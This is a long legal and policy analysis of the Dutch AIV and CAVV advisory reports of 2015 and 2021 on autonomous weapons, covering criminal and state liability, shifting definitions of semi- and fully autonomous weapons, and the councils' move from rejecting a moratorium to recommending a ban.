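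The councils explained that, under Dutch law, a commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of a war crime is liable for that crime. Their two examples were using a weapon in a type of situation it was not developed for and letting inadequately trained operators use it. For the second example, they cited the claims commission for the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which had ruled against Eritrea over a bombing raid by "utterly inexperienced" pilots. But that ruling concerned Eritrea's responsibility as a state, not a commander's guilt.

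The International Criminal Court may apply a stricter test. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. The accused must mean to cause the consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A reckless commander knows only that it may occur. Massingham and McKenzie, who write about legal reviews of weapons, take Article 30 to require knowledge that the consequence was "virtually certain", which excludes recklessness. In the earlier calculation for a busy harbour, the chance that at least one civilian ship would trigger a false match was about 70 per cent. An officer who knew that figure and launched anyway would have accepted a substantial risk, but would not have been virtually certain of hitting a civilian ship.

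In 2015 the councils conceded that most scholars exclude dolus eventualis and that the Court's case law generally points the same way. They wrote that if this reading is correct, there is an accountability gap. They added that the Court could still interpret the article differently and that every national legal system has some version of the concept. The government similarly noted in 2022 that prosecution is primarily a task for national courts, with the Court in The Hague as a backstop. National courts could therefore close the gap in countries willing to try their own officers, but it would remain where a country is unwilling and the case falls to the Court.

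The AIV and CAVV were more confident in their second report, in 2021, writing that dolus eventualis is arguably already part of international criminal law and citing the legal scholar Marta Bo. Boutin, whose paper was the basis for their legal chapter, was more careful. She linked the argument to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the First Additional Protocol, neither of which settles the meaning of Article 30, and thought it could be very difficult to convict operators under current law.

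### Why command responsibility does not cover a machine

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch saw four obstacles to applying this to a weapon:

- A machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires, so there is no underlying crime.
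- The commander will often have no warning of what the machine is about to do.
- Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to prevent the attack.
- The commander lacks effective control if communication fails.

The councils agreed that a weapon is not a subordinate and that the doctrine of command responsibility is for relations between people. It still applies to the people who command and operate the weapon. If an operator uses the munition to sink ferries and the commander knows but does nothing, the commander is liable for the operator's crimes. The councils expected problems where the operator understands the weapon much better than the commander, and wanted the Article 36 procedure to help commanders carry out their responsibilities.

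The limits of command responsibility weaken the councils' position less than Human Rights Watch supposed, because a court can also treat the commander as the user of a weapon and convict him or her of reckless use. Human Rights Watch had considered this argument and answered that a user who did not foresee the unlawful attack would still escape conviction, so the disagreement is about what the commander foresaw.

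### The advantage of not asking

The 2015 report is inconsistent about what commanders must know to be liable. It first says that they are liable if they know, "or should have known", that deployment could result in war crimes. The next paragraph, on Dutch law, requires that they knowingly accept the risk. An officer who never asked which ships carry similar radars could be liable under the first test but not under the second.

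The councils expected the threat of liability to make commanders cautious with complex weapons. Kwik (2026), in *I Plead Ignorance*, describes an opposing incentive to remain ignorant of the risks. Modern AI behaves in unpredictable and unintuitive ways, so its users can remain ignorant even after an incident in which civilians have died. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes after news of such an incident, depending on whether the user looks into it.

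Suppose the munition hits a trawler. If an officer investigates and learns that the munition confuses a common fishing radar with the military one, it would be reckless to launch another in the same waters. Without an investigation, the officer lacks that knowledge and is harder to convict, so users have a reason to neglect the monitoring and post-battle analysis that the law expects of them. In 2015, Human Rights Watch raised the related question of whether one robot's mistake puts commanders on notice about every robot of the same model.

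The 2021 report mentions making operators liable for ordinary or gross negligence as a possible remedy. The councils hoped this would make the whole chain of command pay more attention to risks. Dutch law already punishes some negligence, as in culpable homicide, but international criminal law has not adopted this standard. If the liability also covered commanders, they would have much less to gain from not asking about risks. Even negligence would be hard to prove when algorithms are opaque, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* points out. Still, the idea deserved more than the short passage the councils gave it.

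### Failures that nobody could foresee

In the councils' last situation, people program and deploy the weapon lawfully, but a hack or technical failure then causes an unlawful attack. The councils wrote in 2015 that this does not differ fundamentally from the failure of an ordinary weapon, although the risk grows as weapons become more complex and connected. A commander who knows of a significant risk of failure and launches anyway may be reckless. The councils did not say who would answer for the attack if nobody could have known of the risk.

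In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) considers it inevitable that autonomous weapons will commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases. Human Rights Watch (2016) agrees that it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for something he or she could not have known in advance, but it wants a ban, while Crootof wants states to answer for the harm.

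In 2021 the councils accepted that it is "quite possible that nobody can be held legally liable", because each person may have performed their assigned role properly. They called it "morally indefensible" to convict an operator over an unforeseeable malfunction. Commanders would not be criminally liable either, although the government could impose disciplinary or administrative sanctions on them. Boutin thought that prosecuting programmers for anything but intentional wrongdoing would probably make them scapegoats, since the harm usually results from a mix of design choices, human errors and circumstances. She considered civil liability under national law more suitable for developers.

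This concession narrows the 2015 claim. If accountability means that a person is liable, the councils can no longer say that it can "always be traced back to a human action", but they can still argue that a commander who foresees a substantial risk and accepts it should answer for the result, at least before a national court.

The remaining liability does not cover all foreseeable harm, because an organisation can collectively know things that no single member knows. For example, a developer may know that a munition misreads one model of radar in heavy rain, while a planner knows that the local ferries carry that model and a forecaster expects rain. All three report what they know through the proper channels, but nobody combines the information. If the munition then attacks a ferry, the armed forces could have foreseen it even though no individual did.

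The councils' advice to spread control over many people makes such cases more likely. They wrote that individuals are normally liable only if they had some control over the weapon, so a person with little control may also have little liability. GIGA, a German research institute, sees an "accountability void" when commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers share responsibility. The councils recommended a culture of shared responsibility without "excessive" fragmentation, supported by guidelines, verification tools and certification. Giving one officer the duty to bring together the relevant knowledge before each launch would be a more concrete safeguard.

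### The responsibility of the state

States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Existing law requires that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations (Zigane 2026, *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*).

The first condition, attribution to a state, is usually easy to meet because a state's armed forces are part of the state. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) bases attribution on the commander who authorises the weapon. For weapons that can change their own rules beyond a set framework, it suggests treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state. Attribution is harder if an armed group uses a weapon that a foreign state supplied. In such cases, the International Court of Justice requires effective control by that state,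 while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, such as through planning or coordination. Zigane prefers the overall control test for AI weapons because opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

The councils saw three advantages in state responsibility. States have more money to compensate victims, they can change how they develop and buy weapons, and nobody has to prove that the state intended the harm. A state can be in breach before any harm occurs, for example if it buys from an unreliable producer or neglects testing and training.

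Any state may invoke another state's responsibility for breaching the fundamental rules of humanitarian law and may respond with lawful measures such as suspending arms exports, but Zigane observes that states are reluctant to do so. Victims have fewer options, since they must find a court with jurisdiction and overcome the state's immunity. They can sometimes sue a state in its own courts, as in the Srebrenica case against the Netherlands.

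The requirement of a breach causes the most difficulty when a weapon fails unexpectedly. The table applies the rules to five ways the munition might hit a ferry.

| Cause of the attack on the ferry | Is an individual criminally liable? | Is the state responsible under existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer programmed the ferry's radar signal | Yes | Yes |
| An officer accepted a known, substantial risk | Yes under Dutch law, doubtful at the International Criminal Court | Yes |
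| An officer avoided learning about the risk | Doubtful | Probably, for lack of precaution |
| Nobody combined the available warnings | Probably not | Probably, for lack of care |
| The munition had a fault that proper testing could not reveal | No | Doubtful, because there may be no breach |

### Strict liability

In 2021 the councils proposed considering strict liability for states, especially for technical defects and design flaws. A state would have to pay for the damage even if it had taken every reasonable precaution and broken no rule, which would cover the last ferry case. Their precedent was space law, under which states are liable for damage caused by certain permitted activities. They called strict liability "ideally suited" to autonomous weapons and noted that it would need a new treaty. Boutin also considered it well suited to malfunctions, but "difficult to achieve" because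 of the need for a treaty. She wanted states to focus first on enforcing existing law.

The councils' proposal exempts lawful attacks on military targets, which may cause proportionate harm to civilians. A victim would therefore have to show more than damage, because the state could reply that the munition had worked properly and the death was lawful incidental harm. The councils did not discuss this problem, but Human Rights Watch had described the same difficulty in suits against manufacturers. A munition that kills a fisherman may have worked properly, unlike a satellite that falls on a house. A treaty would have to require the state, which holds the weapon's data, to prove that the attack was lawful.

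Human Rights Watch had already rejected compensation without fault, doubting that many governments would agree to it and arguing that it neither assigns blame nor deters future harm. The deterrence objection is weak because, as Boutin and the councils pointed out, a state that has to pay for every malfunction has a reason to demand better weapons. Compensation does not assign blame, but nobody deserves blame for a failure that was truly unforeseeable. A supporter of a ban can still reply that states should not use weapons that expose civilians to such failures.

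The Dutch government did not commit itself in its response of June 2022. It agreed that strict liability is not part of existing international law on state responsibility, and promised to explore the options for state liability further and include them in the Dutch contribution to the international talks. It also mentioned that SIPRI was studying liability with Dutch co-funding. That study was probably Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published that October. SIPRI noted that nobody disputes the need for human responsibility, but that the policy debate had paid little attention to how it would work in practice.

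## Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous: how the categories changed in 2021

When the AIV and CAVV proposed new rules in 2021, they used the terms "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" weapons with different meanings than in their 2015 report. The difference is clearest for the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars. It was their main example of an autonomous weapon in 2015. In 2021 they listed it as semi-autonomous, although they wrote that they still used the same definition of an autonomous weapon.

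### What the terms meant in 2015

In 2015, the councils defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks a target a person has selected, as most guided missiles do. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own target and carries out an attack nobody can stop. They reserved "fully autonomous" for a weapon that would leave no people anywhere in the targeting process. People would then be "beyond the wider loop", a phrase the councils based on an article by Sean Welsh in *The Conversation*.

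According to the AIV and CAVV, a fully autonomous weapon has two characteristics. It makes or learns its own rules, so it can attack targets that nobody programmed into it. It also runs the whole targeting process, from setting the military objective to choosing when and where to attack. For example, an autonomous munition might look for one type of radar in an area that a commander has chosen, while a fully autonomous one might calculate that the enemy's fuel depots are more important targets and attack those instead. One of the councils' eleven recommendations was to distinguish between autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

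Few others used "fully autonomous" so strictly. In their request for advice, the ministers had described fully autonomous weapons as able to select targets and apply potentially lethal force without human intervention, which is close to what the councils called simply "autonomous". Taken literally, this description covers the Harpy, though the ministers also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Human Rights Watch and ICRAC, which wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", were likewise concerned with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Because the councils reserved the term for a distant possibility, they could agree that fully autonomous weapons would be beyond human control and still defend the use of weapons like the Harpy.

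### The two categories of 2021

In their second report, the AIV and CAVV stopped using the loop terms, which they said had not helped the international effort to clarify concepts and rules. They listed the discarded terms as "in the loop", "on the loop" and "beyond the loop", but left out "out of the loop", the only class that matched their 2015 definition. The omission may be a slip, but that class is also the hardest to place in the new scheme.

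The new scheme divides autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous ones, over which people can have meaningful control, and fully autonomous ones, over which they have none. The councils considered this distinction so important that they criticised two members of parliament, Sven Koopmans and Salima Belhaj, for proposals on autonomous weapons that did not make it clearly.

Defining the categories by human control has a drawback. An engineer can establish whether a weapon can change its own target criteria, but whether people have meaningful control over it depends partly on how they use it. With the earlier example of a munition that hunts missile boats by their radar, the commander has far more control over open water than over a harbour town, although the weapon is the same. The councils partly avoided this problem by requiring only that control over a semi-autonomous weapon be possible. On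 that basis the munition is semi-autonomous everywhere, and launching it over the harbour is an unlawful use of a permitted weapon. But this only works if control over the munition is possible, and the two schemes that the councils borrowed to explain their categories lead to different conclusions about whether it is.

### The French category

To explain what they meant by semi-autonomous, the councils used a category from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry, "partially autonomous lethal weapon systems". These fall between automatic weapons, which repeat simple, predetermined tasks, and fully autonomous weapons, which guide themselves entirely and learn by themselves. A partially autonomous weapon can determine whether it is appropriate to act, using criteria that people have programmed, but it cannot change those criteria by itself or initiate lethal force without human intervention.

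The limit on changing criteria is fairly clear, but the limit on initiating lethal force depends on what counts as human intervention. If launching the weapon is enough, the Harpy is within the limit, as is every other weapon that meets the 2015 definition, because that definition requires a human decision to deploy the weapon. The Harpy is outside the limit if a person has to approve the strike itself.

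The councils must have thought that launching was enough, since they gave the Harpy as an example of the category. Their other examples were the Kargu-2, a Turkish rotor drone that navigates by itself, the American Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs, which detect targets independently, and the Sea Hunter, an unmanned warship. They credited an article by Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer in *War on the Rocks* about the French committee's opinion. The Harpy therefore seems to have changed category because the councils adopted the French scheme, not because they had looked at the weapon again. They list it without mentioning that they had classified it differently six years earlier.

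The councils added their own example, the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone. They complained that people regularly and wrongly call it a fully autonomous weapon or a "killer robot", when its crew controls it remotely and can make adjustments at any time. They were right, but the Reaper sits oddly in the same category as the Harpy, which cannot be recalled once launched. It is also doubtful whether the Reaper fits the French description, because the councils did not suggest that it determines anything from programmed criteria. Their semi-autonomous category is so wide that the label indicates very little about what people can do during an attack.

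### The five-level scale

The councils also wanted a broader view of autonomy, and for this they used a scale by Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, as developed by Amoroso and Tamburrini. It has five levels:

1. A person finds and selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. The weapon proposes several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. The weapon chooses a target but may attack only after a person has approved it.
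4. The weapon chooses and attacks targets while a person supervises it and can overrule it or break off the attack.
5. The weapon chooses and attacks targets to achieve goals set during planning or at activation, and people have no further part in the attack.

The AIV and CAVV classify level five weapons as fully autonomous, meaning they are no longer under any human control, and the other four levels as partially autonomous, with some meaningful human control.

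The scale largely restores the classes that the councils had just abandoned. Levels one to three correspond to a human in the loop, level four to a human on the loop, and level five to a human out of the loop. The scale has no separate level for the weapon that the councils called fully autonomous in 2015. That weapon would set its own goals, but even a level-five weapon pursues goals that someone defined beforehand. The councils nevertheless wrote that the scale covers all currently conceivable forms of autonomy.

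The same part of the report includes a diagram from TNO, the Dutch research organisation, captioned "a fully autonomous system". The system observes its surroundings, uses a model of the world to assess what each possible action would achieve, and identifies the most valuable action using a "goal function", which measures how well an outcome serves the system's task. It then decides, acts and starts again in the changed surroundings. The councils explained that such a system chooses from a series of predefined actions. It does not have to set its own goals or rewrite its own rules, so even a fairly simple munition could work this way.

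### Where the scale came from

The councils cited a 2020 work for the scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini had presented it in nearly the same words in 2019, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, after changing levels four and five of Sharkey's version. They meant the levels for the "then" part of their "if-then" rules, which prescribes what people must do, and not for sorting weapons into types. They wanted level one or two as the default. Level three could be enough for targets that staff had prepared in advance, or on the high seas and in deserts if no civilians were present. They would accept level four only for purely defensive weapons and considered level five incompatible with meaningful human control.

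On this approach, the same weapon can be at different levels on different missions. Suppose someone fires several missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini place this at level one because a person chose that line of tanks, although it looks like level five. They consider a Brimstone missile that searches a designated area for targets a borderline case, since no person has chosen the targets it finds. They add that an earlier Brimstone, which had only this autonomous mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the British air force therefore issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version, so that people could select the target.

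In the paper that criticises the Dutch wider-loop approach, Amoroso and Tamburrini also considered whether a commander can make up for the lack of later involvement by limiting the weapon beforehand, an arrangement known as "boxed autonomy". They thought this insufficient unless the area and time are so restricted that every targeting decision is entirely and reliably traceable to a person. They were especially worried about munitions that loiter for a long time, such as a newer version of the Harpy, because the conditions that justified the launch may change in the meantime. They also cited a 2019 ICRC statement that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

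The councils therefore adopted a scale from two of their critics, along with the critics' verdict that level five leaves no meaningful human control. But they also kept the wider-loop approach, which they extended in 2021 to a weapon's design and purchase. The two positions are hard to reconcile for the Harpy. If choosing its area, target criteria and launch time gives people control over it, a weapon at level five can be under human control. If it doesn't, the Harpy is not under human control and cannot be semi-autonomous.

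### Do the councils still use the 2015 definition?

The councils reprinted the 2015 definition in full and wrote that they "continue to use" it. They also wrote that they had kept the other 2015 definitions intact, apart from changes to the loop terms and the concept of autonomy. Several passages in the second report cast doubt on this.

The clearest sign of the change is a sentence that appears in both reports in almost the same form. In 2015, the AIV and CAVV followed their definition by explaining that autonomous weapons have autonomous functions for selecting and engaging specific targets "without human involvement in the narrow loop". In the summary of the second report, they used this sentence to describe *fully* autonomous weapons and ended it at "without human involvement". The omitted words made clear that people were still involved in the wider loop. Without them, the sentence can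 mean either that people play no part in selecting and engaging the target, which is true of every autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense, or that people play no part at all, which would be true only of a fully autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense.

Level five is also very close to the 2015 definition, and the Harpy fits both. At this level, once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and attacks targets by itself to achieve predefined "mission goals", without further human involvement. These goals can be vaguer than the "predefined criteria" in the 2015 definition. An order to suppress the enemy's air defences, for example, leaves a weapon more freedom than an order to attack radars with a certain signal. The 2015 definition also concerns what people are able to do, while level five concerns what they actually do. A munition with a working radio link that nobody monitors would be at level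 five, but it would not be autonomous under the 2015 definition because someone could still stop the attack.

The summary sentence and level five suggest that "fully autonomous" now means what "autonomous" meant in 2015, but the Harpy's new classification suggests otherwise. If the meanings were the same, the Harpy should be fully autonomous, yet the councils classified it as semi-autonomous.

The councils' references to their first report are just as contradictory, because they replace its term "autonomous" with "fully autonomous" in one chapter and "semi-autonomous" in another. In 2021 they wrote that they had noted in 2015 that *fully* autonomous weapons cannot independently apply humanitarian law. In the relevant chapter of the first report, they had made this point about autonomous weapons, and only for the following ten years or so. Later in the second report, they wrote that in 2015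 they had described meaningful human control as an essential precondition for *semi-autonomous* weapons, although that statement was also about autonomous weapons.

The second report reprints the 2015 definition, but the definition no longer determines which weapons the councils call autonomous. They wrote that many of the new autonomous weapons in use are in fact semi-autonomous and gave the Reaper as an example. The Reaper does not meet the 2015 definition, because its crew can intervene at any time, so "autonomous weapon" here can only mean any weapon with some autonomy.

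### Six weapons under both reports

The table below compares the classifications. The councils assigned the labels in the third column, while the levels in the last column follow from the description of each level. The 2015 report does not classify the Kargu-2 or the Reaper, so the table applies the report's classes to them.

| Weapon | 2015 report | Label in the 2021 report | Level on the 2021 scale |
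|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper in automatic mode | Supervised weapon with autonomous functions, but not an autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous | Four |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Five |
| Kargu-2 | Depends on who selects the target and whether anyone can stop the attack | Semi-autonomous | Depends on its use |
| Reaper | Semi-autonomous at most, because people select the target | Semi-autonomous | One |
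| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Weapon with autonomous functions, but not an autonomous weapon | "Lethal autonomous weapon system" | Four in automatic mode under supervision, five without it |
| Weapon that learns its own rules for attacking | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | Five if people set its goals and then leave it alone; none if it sets its own |

The Harpy is the only weapon whose label clearly conflicts with its level on the scale. If the councils had applied the scale to it, they would have had to call it fully autonomous.

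The SGR-A1, a South Korean gun, moved in the opposite direction. The second report discusses it under the heading "A well-known example of a lethal autonomous weapon system". Two chapters earlier, the councils had explained that "lethal autonomous weapon system" is the international term for a fully autonomous weapon used for lethal purposes. They described the gun as having a "relatively high degree of autonomy" and no longer mentioned the mode they had described in 2015, in which people fully control it. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that the gun can reportedly operate in a fully autonomous mode but does not seem to have done so. The second report's categories therefore make the gun appear more autonomous than a munition that nobody can recall, even though people can supervise the gun.

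It is similarly unclear how the councils classified an unarmed robot dog used by the Dutch military police. The councils introduced it as an example of a "non-lethal autonomous system" and called it semi-autonomous two sentences later.

### Three ways to read the change

One explanation is that the councils lowered the threshold, so that "fully autonomous" now covers what they had called "autonomous" in 2015. The summary sentence, level five and the TNO diagram support this. It would also bring the councils' vocabulary closer to that of the ministers and the campaigners. But then the Harpy would be fully autonomous, and the councils would have concluded that people cannot have meaningful control over a kind of weapon they had defended six years earlier. They would surely have explained such a reversal. Their list of the main differences from the first report includes their call for a ban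 and their wider view of autonomy, but not a lower threshold.

Careless drafting could account for some of the contradictions. The councils had decided to drop the loop terms, so they had a reason to delete "in the narrow loop" from the old sentence, and they may have overlooked how much this changed its meaning. The robot dog and sentry gun examples also suggest that nobody checked whether the terms were used consistently across chapters. But the deletion does not explain why a sentence about autonomous weapons came to be about fully autonomous ones. Even if careless drafting caused the conflicts, readers still have to decide which passages to follow.

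The remaining possibility is that the distinction depends on self-learning. A weapon would then be fully autonomous if it could change the rules by which it attacks, and semi-autonomous if people had fixed those rules. The French committee separated its categories this way. The AIV and CAVV used similar language when they explained which weapons nobody can use lawfully. In the summary, these are fully autonomous weapons that "self-learn rules" and attack without human involvement or the possibility of human intervention. The legal chapter contains a similar sentence about machine learning.

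A self-learning test explains why the Harpy is semi-autonomous, since it looks for radar signals that people have specified. The test is also consistent with the councils' claim that they kept their earlier definitions, because in 2015 they already described fully autonomous weapons as making their own rules. If most of the weapons they called autonomous in 2015 now count as semi-autonomous, that would also explain why they write that the first report required meaningful human control over semi-autonomous weapons.

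The text best supports the self-learning test, though not conclusively. The test fits the French category and the classification of every weapon in the table except the SGR-A1. The main evidence against it is level five of the scale, which the councils included in their chapter on definitions and which does not mention learning. This reading assumes that the councils adopted the scale without noticing that the Harpy belongs at its highest level. That is easier to believe than that they changed their view of the Harpy without mentioning it and then put it in the wrong category.

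### What a self-learning test leaves open

Even on this reading, the meaning of "fully autonomous" has changed since 2015. In 2015 it meant a weapon that would run the entire targeting process, including choosing the objective. Under a self-learning test, a munition that people send to a chosen area for 90 minutes is fully autonomous if it can revise its target criteria on the way. It is much easier to imagine a state building such a munition than a weapon that starts its own attacks.

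The councils did not specify how much learning makes a weapon fully autonomous. They wrote that existing semi-autonomous systems are self-learning "to a limited degree only", so some learning must be acceptable. Their two descriptions of unlawful weapons also differ. A neural network that is trained to recognise tanks and does not change after deployment learns no new rules in the field, but a weapon using it might still count as one that applies machine learning "to interpret rules", the legal chapter's wording. The French limit works better because it depends on whether the weapon can change its criteria by itself. A weapon with a fixed network cannot, so it would be semi-autonomous.

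A weapon that keeps learning while an operator watches it is harder to classify. The weapon is at level four, and therefore only partially autonomous, because the operator can break off the attack. Yet it can change its own criteria, so it does not fit the French category on which the councils modelled their semi-autonomous weapons. The councils' description of unlawful weapons doesn't resolve this either, because it combines learning with no human involvement or possibility of intervention.

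The difficulty is that the councils used "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" for two separate questions: whether people can stop an attack, and whether the weapon can change what it attacks. The 2015 definition concerns the first question, and the French category mainly concerns the second. Nobody can stop the radar-hunting munition after launch, but its target criteria are fixed. If the councils lowered the threshold for full autonomy, they wanted states to prohibit this munition. If they meant self-learning to be the test for full autonomy, it is one of the weapons they wanted the Netherlands to be able to develop and buy, provided there were better rules for using it.

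## From rejecting a moratorium to recommending a ban

In October 2015 the AIV and CAVV called a moratorium on autonomous weapons "inexpedient and unfeasible". Six years later they still opposed a moratorium, but they urged the government to pursue a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. They acknowledged that humanitarian law had not changed, but argued that growing investment and military activity had made it more urgent to secure human control.

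### The case against a moratorium

The councils rejected Heyns's call to suspend work on these weapons, arguing both that a moratorium would do little good and that it would not work.

On the first point, the councils relied on existing law. An Article 36 review could identify any weapon that was unlawful in itself. People would remain in the wider loop for at least ten years, and they could refuse to deploy other weapons where an attack would be unlawful. The councils also thought that states needed more research to understand the ethical and legal problems, a point they took from Max Louwerse, a Tilburg specialist they had consulted.

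Heyns had partly anticipated this. He accepted that technology often advances in small steps, which makes it hard to say where the law should intervene. But he feared that "technology creep" could lead unnoticed to a situation that endangers human values, and he wanted states to take stock before that happened. The councils quoted him and recommended that states monitor developments closely.

Their practical objections were more detailed:

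- **Dual use.** Companies develop much of the technology for civilian purposes, and it becomes part of a weapon only when someone combines it with certain hardware.
- **Definition.** States did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, so the councils asked, "a moratorium on what?"
- **Verification.** Inspectors can look for plutonium or uranium, but autonomous weapons depend on software that anyone can write in an ordinary programming language. Inspections would have to cover civilian as well as military companies, which few states would welcome.
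- **Support.** Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan were known to favour a moratorium or a ban.

Verification is the most serious of these problems. Two munitions can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to attack, and a software update can turn one into the other. This is a reason not to rely on inspections, but states have sometimes adopted rules without them, as in the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. States can also prohibit particular uses of a dual-use technology. They have banned chlorine as a weapon, although it is also used to purify drinking water. The objection is stronger against the moratorium that Heyns proposed, which would also have covered testing and production, than against a ban on use.

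It was fair to say that a moratorium lacked support in the 2015 talks. But this was not a strong reason for the Netherlands not to support one, because governments that wait for others to move first help keep the number of supporters low.

### Heyns's objection from human dignity

Heyns also had a moral objection, which practical difficulties do not refute. In 2013 he asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill and when, even if they obey the law and cause fewer deaths than soldiers would. If it is, he argued, no other consideration can justify using such machines.

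By April 2015 he had linked this objection to human control. In his view, humanitarian law rests on the assumption that a human decides whether to carry out a lawful attack. He therefore opposed weapons without meaningful human control even if they could save lives. He added that holding anyone accountable for such a weapon is difficult, and he considered this a further violation of the right to life.

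The councils set out several replies to this view. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expected that machines would eventually follow humanitarian law better than soldiers, because they feel no anger and do not have to kill in self-defence. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from carrying out an unlawful order. Human Rights Watch pointed out that machines lack compassion as well as anger. The law professor Rosa Brooks answered that people, not robots, firebombed Dresden and Tokyo.

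The councils did not take sides between Arkin and his critics, because they thought meaningful human control removed the problem. In their view, the use of lethal force is intentional if a person has made a balanced decision to deploy the weapon, even though the weapon selects the individual target. They also found no rule of customary law restricting killing to face-to-face encounters. Some opponents of autonomous weapons rely on the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. The councils thought the clause's meaning was too disputed to decide the matter.

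This is a good answer to Heyns, who also made control the test and saw some promise in exercising it through limits set before launch. It is less convincing to someone who believes that a human must consider each person's death. An officer who launches a radar-hunting munition has decided to destroy a kind of object. If the munition searched for soldiers instead, the officer would have decided that anyone who matched a description could die. But artillery crews also kill people they never see, so a critic has to explain why leaving the selection to a sensor makes a moral difference.

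### PAX's reaction

In a response published in November 2015, PAX described delegating the decision to kill as outsourcing morality (PAX, 2015). It thought this violated the dignity of the people under attack, of the soldiers, and of the citizens in whose name the soldiers act. PAX believed the decision had to be a conscious choice, so it would have opposed autonomous weapons even if they could comply with humanitarian law.

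Under the heading "the loop as loophole", PAX argued that the wider loop leaves people without meaningful control over the selection and attack of targets. The councils could reply that launching an autonomous weapon is a conscious choice, but PAX held that this choice comes too early. It also objected that the councils had reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that might never exist, which gave readers the feeling that the councils were defining the problem away.

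PAX welcomed the government's request for advice and the attention to meaningful human control, but it thought the report read as if the councils were working towards a position they had already taken. One of its two main complaints, besides the definitions, was that the councils had concentrated on how much autonomy the Netherlands wanted in its own weapons. They had said little about what would happen if many countries and armed groups acquired autonomous weapons, or if such weapons were used against the Netherlands.

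PAX's other complaint was that the councils lacked urgency. About 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had called for a ban that summer, warning that these weapons could be feasible within years, not decades. PAX found it strange that the councils set this estimate aside, and doubted that they could predict even the next ten years. It quoted Frans Timmermans, who had said in 2012 that throughout military history the rules have lagged behind the weapons.

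PAX's most damaging point concerned the Article 36 reviews, on which the councils relied heavily. It wrote that cluster munitions had passed national reviews before many states banned them as unacceptable, and that only a small group of states carried out reviews at all. It added that states had found it necessary to adopt treaties on mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, although opponents of new weapons treaties often argue that existing law is enough.

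The second report dealt with some of these complaints. It has a chapter on geopolitics, discusses terrorist groups at several points and calls for new rules. The councils still held that people can exercise control well before an attack.

### The argument for a ban

In 2021 the AIV and CAVV argued as follows:

1. Every attack must respect distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. A fully autonomous weapon cannot apply these principles by itself. It cannot balance humanity against military necessity, and algorithms are unlikely to be able to do so in future.
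3. No human controls such a weapon, so nobody else applies the principles to its attacks.
4. Its use is therefore already unlawful.
5. States should make this explicit in a new protocol to the CCW that prohibits both developing and using such weapons.

The councils' formal recommendation gives only the second step as the reason these weapons are unlawful. That step is not enough on its own, because a rifle cannot assess proportionality either, and nobody considers rifles unlawful for that reason.

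The councils had made much the same point in 2015. They considered the argument that states should ban autonomous weapons because the weapons might be unable to comply with the law without human intervention. They agreed that weapons would probably be unable to do this for decades, but replied that the people who deploy any weapon, autonomous or not, must judge whether its use is lawful. They called it "a hypothetical exercise" to discuss whether weapons might one day apply the law themselves. In 2021 they gave this inability as a reason for a ban, but did not explain why their earlier reply no longer held.

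The argument therefore depends on the third step. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody has control, this step is true by definition, but states still need a way to recognise such a weapon. The most likely test in the second report is whether the weapon can change its own rules for attacking. A person might still decide where and when to launch a weapon that can do this.

Suppose a navy sends a self-learning munition with 20 minutes of fuel over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. The officer in charge cannot predict which features the munition will use to choose a target, but knows that everything within its reach is a military object. The launch could still be unlawful, for instance if one of the crews has surrendered, but not merely because the munition cannot assess proportionality.

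Unpredictability is a better basis for a ban. In 2015 the councils wrote that commanders cannot be certain of complying with the law if nobody can predict how a weapon will behave. In 2021 they cited the ICRC's view that states should ban autonomous systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can control as the law requires. A munition that rewrites its own target criteria could fall under that prohibition in most places where armed forces would want to use it. This argument fits the councils' 2015 view that legal duties bind people, because it concerns what the commander can know.

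The fifth step also goes further than the fourth. Even if every use of a weapon is unlawful, developing it may still be lawful. Article 36 requires a review but does not prohibit the research. The councils presented the protocol as spelling out an implicit prohibition, yet a ban on development would be partly new law. There may be good reasons for such a ban, such as the risk that a government will use a weapon in a crisis once it has one, but the councils would have had to argue for it separately.

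### Why a ban but not a moratorium?

By 2021, according to the councils, 30 countries wanted a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. The councils still rejected the idea and repeated their objections about dual use, definitions and support.

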